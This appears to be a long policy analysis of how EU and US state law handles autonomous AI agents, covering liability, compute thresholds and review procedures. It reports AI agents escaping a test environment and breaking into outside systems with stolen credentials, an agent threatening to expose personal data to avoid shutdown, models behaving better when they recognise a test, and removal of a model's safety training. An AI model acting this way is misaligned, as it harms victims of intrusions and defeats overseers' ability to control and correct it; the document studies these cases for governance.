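The EU AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that legislators wrote a broad definition of "AI system" so that they would not have to keep updating it as designs changed. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions cover agents, though it calls its thinking "only preliminary". Since August 2026, for example, the act's transparency rules have applied to agents that talk to people. The law therefore applies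 to agents, but it can be difficult to work out which duties apply and who has them.

### A general agent has no fixed purpose

Whether an AI system counts as high-risk under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the developer describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. This test works for the job-screening agent, which the software firm sells for that single purpose. It works less well for a general office agent, which can draft a budget and then rank job applicants without any change to its software.

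The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general agent as high-risk unless its developer consistently excludes high-risk uses in everything from contracts to advertising. A line in the terms of service excluding those uses would not be enough if the developer's own examples promoted them. The guidelines will not be binding even after the Commission adopts a final version.

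Suppose a recruiter at the hospital group asks a general office agent to rank the nurses' applications. If the agent's developer never ruled out recruitment, the agent was high-risk from the start and the developer should have carried out a conformity assessment. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that presents a safety test for agents, also places the duties on the agent's developer, on the grounds that a user cannot change the purpose a company supplied a system for.

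If the developer did rule out recruitment, the hospital group has probably given the agent a new purpose and become its "provider" in law. The original developer would normally have to help the group assess the agent, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that this duty disappears if the developer clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The hospital group would then have to assess a product it can't inspect. It would do better to buy a tool made for recruitment and forbid staff to use the office agent for that purpose.

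*Mind The Gap* (2026) calls the act's reliance on a fixed purpose its "foundational flaw", because an agent works out its own steps and the developer can't foresee them. That goes too far, because a developer may not know which website an office agent will open but can easily foresee that someone will ask it to rank job applicants.

More practically, Nannini and colleagues suggest that developers list every outside action their agent can take, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A customer-service agent that issues refunds, for instance, mostly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, but it becomes high-risk if a company uses it in credit decisions. Such a list would not settle every case. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI, although the experts were working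 in 2023 from a draft of the act.

### Companies use models before they release them

Many of the AI Act's duties begin when a company puts a system on the market or into service. Research, testing and development before that point are exempt, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Yet developers usually give their own staff the most capable models first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal models that comply with any request, and internal agents that may be able to change a company's code or start training runs. Staff can keep adjusting these agents without a numbered release that would prompt a review.

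The act may still cover some of this work, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than twenty legal texts and found that lawyers could usually read "deploy" to include internal use. But a developer could claim that an agent that writes its training software counts as research, and a regulator would rarely know enough about the agent to disagree.

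California and New York explicitly cover internal use. Large developers there must review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that neither state defines the word. A developer could argue that a test lasting a few days is not extensive, even if hundreds of agents take part.

California has since turned to older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, using the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Neither law depends on whether OpenAI had released the models. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its controls.

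According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators the details (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

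The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be only $400,000. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for an order that OpenAI change its practices, which would matter far more. But the case could take years. California's public nuisance case against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement.

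### One agent can have several makers

The AI Act assumes that the model's developer, the system's developer and the deployer can get the information they need from one another. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent may also use tools from companies that fit none of these roles.

Suppose the job-screening agent checks candidates' registrations with a free service it found online. For one candidate, the service returns the record of a suspended nurse with the same name, and the agent rejects her. The AI company supplied a model that worked as described. The software firm did not choose the service, and the hospital group was right to tell the agent to reject suspended nurses. The candidate can use data protection law to have the false record corrected, but it will be hard to establish who should pay for her lost job.

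The act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its tools, though it exempts most free and open-source tools. These agreements help little if the agent picks its own tools as it works. The software firm could avoid the problem by giving the agent a fixed list of approved services and keeping a record of what each one returns.

Supervision is also divided, with a national authority overseeing the job-screening agent and the Commission's AI Office overseeing its model. The AI Office would supervise both if one company had made them. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information that companies already have to report, because no single company can see the interactions among many agents.

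Courts can sometimes hold a supplier responsible even if it would prefer that its customers bear the responsibility. In July 2024, the judge in the Workday case allowed the plaintiff to pursue a claim that the software company had acted as the employers' agent when it screened applicants. If that claim succeeds at trial, a supplier could be liable for discrimination even though the employer made the final decision.

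Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want supervision to concentrate on the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates an agent's models and tools. This is a sensible place to start because the company that connects the models and tools can usually limit which ones the agent may use. Supervising that company would not excuse the makers of the models and tools, who may be the only people able to fix a fault in them.

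### Nobody can recall an open-weight model

EU authorities can order an AI system withdrawn or recalled, and can ask other businesses to cut off the online connections through which customers reach it, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. These powers work well against a model that runs only on its developer's computers. They work less well against an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can't delete the copies people have downloaded. An authority could have the files removed from the main hosting sites, but anyone with a copy could post them again.

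Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability in its model can publish a safer version, but people who want that ability will keep the old one.

The law still applies to businesses that use open-weight models. If the software firm built its agent on one, it would have the same duties as before, with the advantage that no AI company could replace the model without the firm's consent. The harder cases involve users who ignore the law or whom nobody can identify.

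Developers of open-weight models need to find dangerous abilities before they publish the weights. They could first offer a model only through their own servers for several months, then publish the weights if no serious problem appeared. This would delay researchers and small companies that rely on open models, but a ban would harm them much more.

### One task can cross several borders

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use their AI's output, but it is harder to enforce abroad. The Commission can fine a company, but it relies on national authorities for physical measures such as forced entry, and those authorities have no such powers outside their own countries.

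Suppose the job-screening agent runs on servers in Virginia, uses a translation service in Singapore, and assesses a nurse in Manila who has applied to a hospital in Munich. German officials can deal with the hospital, and with the software firm if that firm has an EU office. They may struggle to get records from the translation service, even if a bad translation caused the nurse's rejection.

Rules that depend on a user's identity or location can also block people they don't target. In 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. DeBardeleben recounts that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone.

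### What people have built and what they have only proposed

Lawyers and engineers have suggested several ways to make agents fit the law better. Most combine working techniques with a legal structure that does not exist yet.

| Remedy | Built or tested | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and registers | Software that identifies an agent and checks its technical permissions | A public register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or company |
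| Law-following AI | Training that makes models refuse some illegal requests; experiments in which agents broke explicit rules | A reliable test of whether an agent will obey the law in use; legal duties for agents themselves |
| Proof before action | A prototype, public since May 2026 | A legal requirement to use it; evidence from everyday use |
| Legal personhood | Companies and other non-human legal persons | The same status for an AI agent |

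### Identifiers and registers

Services Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal only when the company emailed it, 83 days after the breach. If the agent's requests had carried an identifier, the agency could have found out on the first day whom to call.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether whoever gave the permission had the authority to give it. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems and the Illinois list of large frontier developers would not help much, because neither would identify an agent to the owner of a server it visits.

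Blycha and colleagues propose a register that links each agent to an identified person or company. As the agent worked, software would compare its actions with legal limits attached to its registration. Cancelling the agent's authority would serve as a "legal kill switch". They list empirical validation among the open questions.

Number plates work for cars partly because the police can stop a car without one. Blycha and colleagues suggest that organisations should similarly admit only registered agents. A bank or a government portal could do this, but on the open web an unregistered agent can look like an ordinary visitor. An agent can also use someone else's identity. OpenAI's agent used stolen credentials in the Hugging Face attack, so a check based on those credentials could have identified the wrong person. Blycha and colleagues also warn of unregistered agents that copy themselves.

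A register seems worthwhile for agents that sign contracts or move money, because most of their operators are honest businesses that would gain from being easy to identify. It would do little against an agent that had escaped. The register should list systems and their operators rather than individual copies, because a company can start hundreds of copies of an agent in an afternoon.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

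In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design agents to refuse to break the law, even when a user orders them to. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would do anything for their owners. Human employees have a good reason to refuse to commit crimes for a boss, because they can go to prison. Under their proposal, the law would place duties directly on agents without giving them rights, making them legal actors but not legal persons. In high-risk settings, especially in government, an agent would have to be certified as law-following before anyone could use it.

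*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes precedents for regulating AI agents without making them legal persons. In Spain, investment funds and communities of property owners are not legal persons, but they have their own tax numbers and people can sue them. Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, hold separate assets and need the financial regulator's approval before they operate. An AI agent could similarly have a reserve of money for fines and damages, a company to represent it, and a permit that a regulator could withdraw. Major retraining could require a new review.

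The comparison is weaker for deterrence. A fund obeys the law because the people who run it can lose their jobs or licences. DeBardeleben points out that an agent has no career or freedom to lose. A fine on its pool of money would change its behaviour only if the company behind it responded. Giving agents a strong interest in their own survival might make penalties more effective, but he warns that such agents could resist being switched off or hide their faults.

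Another idea is to reward agents for obeying. Hernandez Delgado describes a draft proposal by Gabriel Weil, the law professor who suggested punitive damages for near misses. Trusted people would sign contracts on an agent's behalf and promise to pass the benefits on to it. The agent could not enforce that promise in court, so it would have no legal rights of its own. The scheme assumes that an agent wants something those people can give it, which may not be true of current agents.

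Hernandez Delgado mainly doubts whether developers can make agents follow the law reliably. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues, an agent in a simulated company read emails showing that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they dropped the plan. Other researchers have found that models can often recognise a test and may behave better during it. An agent could therefore pass a certification exam and break the law afterwards, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". Suggested safeguards include a benchmark to detect differences between an agent's behaviour during and after a test, and monitoring for as long as the agent is in use.

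It can also be hard to say what the law requires. If a manager told the job-screening agent to reject every applicant over fifty, the agent clearly should refuse. An instruction to favour recent graduates is harder to judge, because it puts older applicants at a disadvantage but an employer can sometimes justify it. An agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would be of little use. An agent that obeyed only the exact words of the law might find harmful ways around them. Following the law's purpose, however, requires value judgments, which O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

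Law-following looks most promising for clear prohibitions, such as the ban on breaking into other people's computers. Developers could test agents on a short list of such prohibitions without waiting for legislators to create a new kind of legal actor.

### Proof before a consequential action

Under the approach in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026), an AI agent can plan as it likes but can't carry out a dangerous action until independent services have confirmed that certain conditions hold. The same principle applies to pharmacists, who need a valid prescription from someone entitled to write it but don't need to know how the doctor reached the decision.

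One of the paper's examples is the release of new software. Suppose the software firm has a coding agent that has finished an update to the job-screening tool:

1. The agent declares that it wants to release the update. A control program, called the hub, gives this request a random identifier and lists the evidence it needs.
2. The agent contacts three separate services, which report on the software tests, the code review and a scan for security flaws. Each service adds the identifier and an expiry time to its result and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The agent doesn't have the keys, so it can't forge a result.
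3. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, that the results belong to this request, and that none is missing or out of date.
4. The hub applies fixed rules. The software must pass its tests, which must cover at least 80 per cent of the code. The update also needs at least two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious security flaws.
5. If the update meets every rule, the hub releases it or gives the agent a permit for that action alone.
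6. The hub records the decision and the evidence in a log that reveals any later tampering, so an outside auditor can check both.

The firm could also require a signed result showing that a new model has passed a bias test before the model starts ranking nurses. A recruiter's signature could be one of the conditions for sending a rejection letter.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges the method's limits. The hub can confirm that a service signed a result, but not that the result is true. Someone still has to decide which actions are dangerous enough to need proof. An agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each meet the rules. Collecting the evidence also takes time, so the method is unsuitable for thousands of routine actions.

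The hub also works only if the agent has no other way to act. OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw, and an agent with that ability might also bypass the hub. For ordinary business agents, the hub is still the most practical of the four remedies, because a company can adopt it without a new law and it depends much less on the agent's good behaviour than law-following does.

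### Legal personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies have this status, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status for the most advanced robots, as "electronic persons". The practical argument is that an injured person would have one obvious defendant with its own money or insurance, and would not have to prove whether the model, a tool or the user's instructions caused the harm. Personhood might also make it clearer who is bound when two agents make a contract. Some philosophers argue that a conscious AI would deserve rights for its own sake, but those rights would not settle who should pay for the damage it does.

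More than 150 experts opposed the idea of electronic persons in a 2018 open letter, and the European Parliament concluded in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality. The US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

A common fear is that owners would use an agent's legal status to protect themselves. Suppose a company gives an agent ownership of €1 million and the agent causes €20 million of harm. If only the agent is liable, the victims recover 5 per cent of their losses and the company keeps what it has already earned from the agent. Companies can already limit their losses by setting up subsidiaries, but creating a new agent for every risky job might be even easier. The same danger exists without full personhood. One feature Hernandez Delgado looks for in a legal model for agents is that people connected with them should not automatically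 be personally liable.

Air Canada defended itself against a customer's claim by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told the customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

If agents were legal persons, the airline's argument would have been much stronger. A legislature could still make developers and deployers pay whatever an agent could not. But suing the agent would then give victims little more than they could get from compulsory insurance for its developer or deployer.

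## Keeping the rules up to date

Legislators could fix several of the mismatches between the law and autonomous agents by changing a definition or a number. But they would soon have to update the law again, because technology usually changes faster than legislation. Some laws therefore set out how and when officials must revise them. These procedures differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Method | How it works | If nobody acts |
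|---|---|---|
| Review clause | An authority must re-examine the law at set times | The law stays as it is |
| Sunset clause | The law lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The law disappears |
| Delegated power | The legislature lets officials change a list or a number without a new statute | The old list or number stays |
| Outside standards | The law relies on technical standards that expert bodies write and revise | Companies have requirements but little detail on how to meet them |

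### The AI Act's schedule of reviews

The EU AI Act relies mainly on review clauses. The European Commission's *Article 112* gives the dates by which the Commission must report.

| Date | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | The high-risk uses listed in Annex III and the prohibited practices |
| By 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether Annex III needs new areas, and whether transparency rules and supervision need changes |
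| By 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| By 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole act, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency |
| By 2 August 2031 | How well authorities have enforced the act |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 but did not change these review dates. The Commission must therefore report on whether Annex III needs new areas when the rules for recruitment tools have applied for only eight months. The rules for AI in regulated products will begin on the day the report is due.

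The first yearly review had the same problem. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) appeared on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the act came into force. Officials consulted the member states, received 547 responses from companies and the public, and sorted 3,791 incidents from a database compiled mostly from news reports. About 30 per cent of the incidents were relevant enough to study closely. But the incident data ended in May 2025, so even the newest incidents were almost a year old on publication, and the prohibitions had applied for only four months of the period covered.

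Most of the member states that responded thought it was too early to change either list, and the Commission largely agreed. One country suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission replied that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, but it promised to monitor the risk. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. A ban on systems *intended* for malware would probably not have covered those agents, but reviewers using evidence from 2026 would at least have had to discuss them.

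The review did find one gap, AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The amended act bans such systems. Parliament voted for the ban 27 days after the report appeared, so the negotiators had almost certainly agreed on it already. Public anger in January over images from the chatbot Grok probably did more than the review to bring about the ban.

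### Changing a list without a new statute

Under Article 97, the Commission can amend some parts of the act through "delegated acts". For example, it can add a use to Annex III or change the 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

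According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), most of these powers last for five years from 1 August 2024. They then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time. The yearly reviews continue only as long as the powers do, so if Parliament revoked the power to update Annex III, it could also end the yearly check on whether the annex needs updating.

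The European Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission could add a new kind of hiring tool this way. This power is less useful for chatbots that offer emotional support, which several respondents to the review wanted to classify as high-risk. The Commission found that most of these chatbots fit none of the listed uses. Adding a new area or a new prohibition requires a full legislative amendment.

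Officials may also leave a delegated power unused. An EU law on pesticides and disinfectants gave the Commission until December 2013 to adopt criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. It missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission two years after the deadline. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. The AI Act mostly permits the Commission to update the Act's lists without requiring it to, so a similar lawsuit would be harder to win.

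### What the American states require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change who the law covers by revising its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider technical progress, international standards, and whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply to it. New York and Illinois also require yearly reports with recommended changes.

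The legislature doesn't have to act on any of these reports, and an agency can't change the statute's definitions. New York's new office can at least write further rules. SB 813, the California law on voluntary auditing, gives officials more power by requiring the Government Operations Agency to revise its criteria for designating auditors. The agency can therefore drop an outdated criterion without a legislative vote. This suits auditing because its methods will probably change several times before legislators return to the subject.

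### Why the thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26

California's officials will find the threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models the hardest number to defend. It comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023, which required companies to report on models above that line. No known model had reached it at the time. GPT-4, then the most capable model, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, so the order was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the threshold.

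In December 2023, EU negotiators chose a threshold of 10^25 because they wanted to cover the best models that already existed. The Commission said at the time that this would include GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Neither number marks a point at which models become dangerous.

Computation still has advantages as a legal test. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that it is measurable and detectable, and that only a few companies make the necessary chips. Models trained with more computation have usually been more capable. Developers can also estimate how much computation they will use before training starts, but they can test a model's abilities only afterwards.

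### How many models exceed them

By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have. It estimated that only two of the 33 had passed 10^26, and one of those estimates was speculative. The numbers must be considerably higher now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will pass the American threshold of 10^26 under three assumptions about investment.

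| Models above 10^26 operations | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower compute threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's projections leave out obscure models and count all versions built on one training run as a single model, so regulators may have to deal with more.

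Epoch AI found that developers trained two models with more than 10^23 operations in 2020, and released more than forty in 2023. A rule using that threshold would have covered only the most advanced systems in 2020, but dozens of ordinary ones three years later.

Growth in the number of models above the threshold matters more in the EU than in the American states. Illinois requires one audit for each large developer, however many models the developer has, but the EU's AI Office has to supervise every model above the threshold. By the end of 2028, there could be twice as many such models as the office had employees in 2025.

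### How cheaper training weakens the measure

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models, but it would make another problem worse. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If a model took C operations, then after t months a developer could match it with:

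C / 2^(t/8)

At that rate, an equally capable model needs only a tenth of the original computation after 27 months. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. A developer could have matched it with fewer than 10^26 from about August 2026, and the state laws would not have applied to the newer model. The estimate is uncertain, but the computation needed is clearly falling. Over time, a fixed threshold covers more models that no longer matter much and misses models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

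Developers can also build on someone else's work by training a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation) or by fine-tuning an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

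Inference, the computation a model performs each time someone uses it, also weakens training thresholds. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations may need only 10^24 if the model does enough inference. None of the threshold laws the paper surveys imposes a duty based on inference. A company could therefore train a model well below the threshold, run it as an agent that works on one task for a week, and get results that legislators expected only from much larger models.

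### What could replace them

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests adding the logarithms of both kinds of computation, with weights a and b:

a · log(training operations) + b · log(inference operations)

Suppose the weights are equal and the logarithms are to base 10. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train and 10^13 to answer a question scores 26 + 13 = 39. One that takes 10^24 to train and 10^15 to answer also scores 39, although only the first is above the American threshold. The score is hard to calculate because the user often decides how long a model works. A developer could calculate the score at the highest setting it offers, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download and run for as long as they like.

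Another option is a moving threshold that covers any model trained with more than a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, about eleven models would qualify in 2030, a manageable number. But the law would stop covering older models as the largest training runs grew, even though those models would be no safer than before, and the largest run might be secret.

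Legislators could instead choose which companies to regulate by how much they spend on AI research, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025. The rules would then cover what a company does with its unreleased models, however efficiently it trained them. But they would miss a small firm that fine-tuned someone else's model for a dangerous purpose.

The most direct measure is what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a network unaided. But these tests go out of date too, a model may perform badly on purpose, and testing has to come after training. For that reason, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that computation should serve as a first filter to identify which developers' models need a closer look. This seems the best use for it. A legislature could set a fairly low threshold for inexpensive duties, such as running a standard set of tests, and use the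 results to decide who takes on the expensive ones.

The EU already does part of this. Its threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut with evidence about its model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering its abilities and number of users. California has no such route, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would stay outside SB 53 until the legislature changed the law.

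### The standards that came late

The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to outside standards. It requires high-risk systems to be accurate, for example, but doesn't specify how a developer should test a recruitment tool. A developer that follows an official "harmonised" standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Experts can revise a standard without a vote in Parliament, so revising standards should be the fastest way to keep the rules current.

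The standards have been slow to arrive. The Commission requested them from two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the organisations missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. The first standard, which covers quality management systems, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The others were still in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

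Standards committees are made up of volunteers, many of them from companies, who work by consensus. They had to turn phrases about fundamental rights into procedures an engineer could follow. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the main AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Companies know the technology best, but it is questionable to give them so much say in how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool.

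### The 2026 amendment

The rules for recruitment tools and other Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying them six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Parliament had approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. They signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. The amendment postponed the Annex III rules by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to its preamble, it did so because late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

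The delay will last much longer than sixteen months for some products. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. For example, if the software firm sold its job-screening agent to one hospital in November 2027, it could sell the same version to others in 2030 without a conformity assessment. This gives developers a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements, even though such software needs regular correction. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

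The amendment also took away some of the Commission's ways to fill in the details. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for the plans developers use to monitor high-risk systems after sale. It will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

### Adjustment or retreat?

Supporters saw the delay as practical. Most member states wanted changes to the timetable, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an analysis by Philip Haynes of the University of Brighton. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry, and large technology companies lobbied for more time. Some civil society organisations called the amendment a retreat from hard-won rights.

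Others thought it changed too little. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who believes the act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

It was reasonable, though not necessary, to postpone rules that few companies knew how to follow and few authorities were ready to enforce. Companies can comply without harmonised standards, and a shorter postponement with interim guidance would have protected job applicants sooner. The exemption for systems already on sale is harder to justify, because late standards are no reason to exempt a product once the standards exist. If the remaining standards are late again and legislators respond with another postponement, the charge that they are retreating will be much more convincing.

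The Commission's idea of tying the date to the standards would have avoided a second emergency amendment if the standards arrived early, but its final deadline was the same one the EU adopted. Any such link also rewards delay, because companies that dislike a rule sit on the committees that write the standards and could postpone the rule by taking longer to write them.

### Do sunset clauses work?

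A sunset clause forces legislators to return to a law, which a review clause can't do. It also requires the law's supporters to win a vote to keep it, whereas opponents would normally need a majority to repeal it. With a sunset clause, opponents only need to block the renewal or wait for the legislature to run out of time.

If a legislature has an 80 per cent chance of renewing a law on schedule each time, the chance that the law gets through five renewals without lapsing is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. Few people had argued for ending the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects American companies from some lawsuits when they share information about hackers. It still expired at the end of September 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only for a short period.

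Renewal can also become routine. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire after four years so that Congress could see how officials used them. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. In other cases, uncertainty about renewal attracts lobbying. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that expiring tax rules let politicians collect campaign contributions repeatedly from the same interest groups. AI companies have more to spend than most of those groups, and a frontier AI law that expired every three years would give them a regular occasion to lobby.

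American states have tried sunsets on a large scale. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, under which many of its agencies would close unless legislators renewed them after a review. Some 35 other states followed within a few years, but about a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws by 1990. Legislators found that the reviews took a lot of time and seldom closed anything important. Texas, which gives the work to a commission with its own staff, has had better results, abolishing or merging around ninety agencies. Sunsets appear to work when reviewers have the time and expertise to do the review properly. With such reviewers, a clause that only requires a review might achieve much of the same without the risk of a lapse.

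A legislature could get some of the pressure of a sunset clause by applying one to a single number, such as the 10^26 threshold. The threshold might expire every two years unless officials confirmed or replaced it. If they did neither, a lower threshold would take effect automatically, so companies would have a reason to want the review done on time.

### Planned adaptation and experiments

In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen described what they called planned adaptation, in which a regulator commits in advance to reconsider a rule and pays for research to inform that decision. They looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that did both and found only a handful. One of the best was the programme for air quality limits, which the Environmental Protection Agency must review every five years with advice from outside scientists. The agency has often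 missed the deadline, and environmental groups have repeatedly sued to enforce it.

By this definition, the AI Act's yearly review is only partly adaptive. The law sets the date, but the Commission had to rely on news reports of incidents because the act's reporting rules had not yet taken effect. Reviews under the state laws should be more adaptive because officials will receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk before they recommend changes, though the narrow definition of an incident will limit what they learn.

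Experimental legislation goes further by applying a rule to some people or places for a limited time and comparing the results. Sofia Ranchordás, who studied such laws in a 2014 book, sees them as a way for legislators to learn before they commit. For example, a country deciding whether hiring tools should have a new bias test after every change of model or only once a year could randomly assign employers to one rule or the other. If 20 per cent of tools tested yearly had a serious fault and the stricter rule cut this to 10 per cent, the study would need about 200 employers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

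Job applicants would have less protection with employers under the weaker rule, which seems unfair. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar inequality in 2008. It allowed the EU carbon market to cover only some industries at first, because the scheme was new and legislators meant to review it. There are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial.

The AI Act's nearest equivalent is the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision. Each member state should have at least one in operation by August 2027. The Commission hopes that sandboxes will reveal gaps in the law. They may, but participation is voluntary, and the companies most likely to cause trouble may not take part.

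### Colorado's AI Act

A law also has to stay in force long enough for anyone to learn from it. Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the first broad state law on AI in decisions about hiring, lending, housing and similar matters. It would have required a hospital group in Colorado to assess the job-screening agent for discrimination every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification.

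Polis had doubts from the start and asked legislators to improve the act before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed the start to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop the act, and the US Justice Department joined the case. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that begins on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the yearly assessments and relies mainly on telling people when an automated tool has affected a decision, and letting them correct their data and ask for human review. In October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026) still described Colorado as the test case for state regulation.

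The original act never applied to a single hiring decision, so nobody knows whether its assessments would have caught discrimination or just produced paperwork. The EU also amended its high-risk rules before they had applied to anyone. In both cases, the long gap between passing the law and applying it gave companies time to prepare, but also gave opponents time to push for changes. A legislature could apply the cheapest duties sooner, such as keeping records, so that it has some evidence when people demand changes.

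### Federal attempts to override state laws

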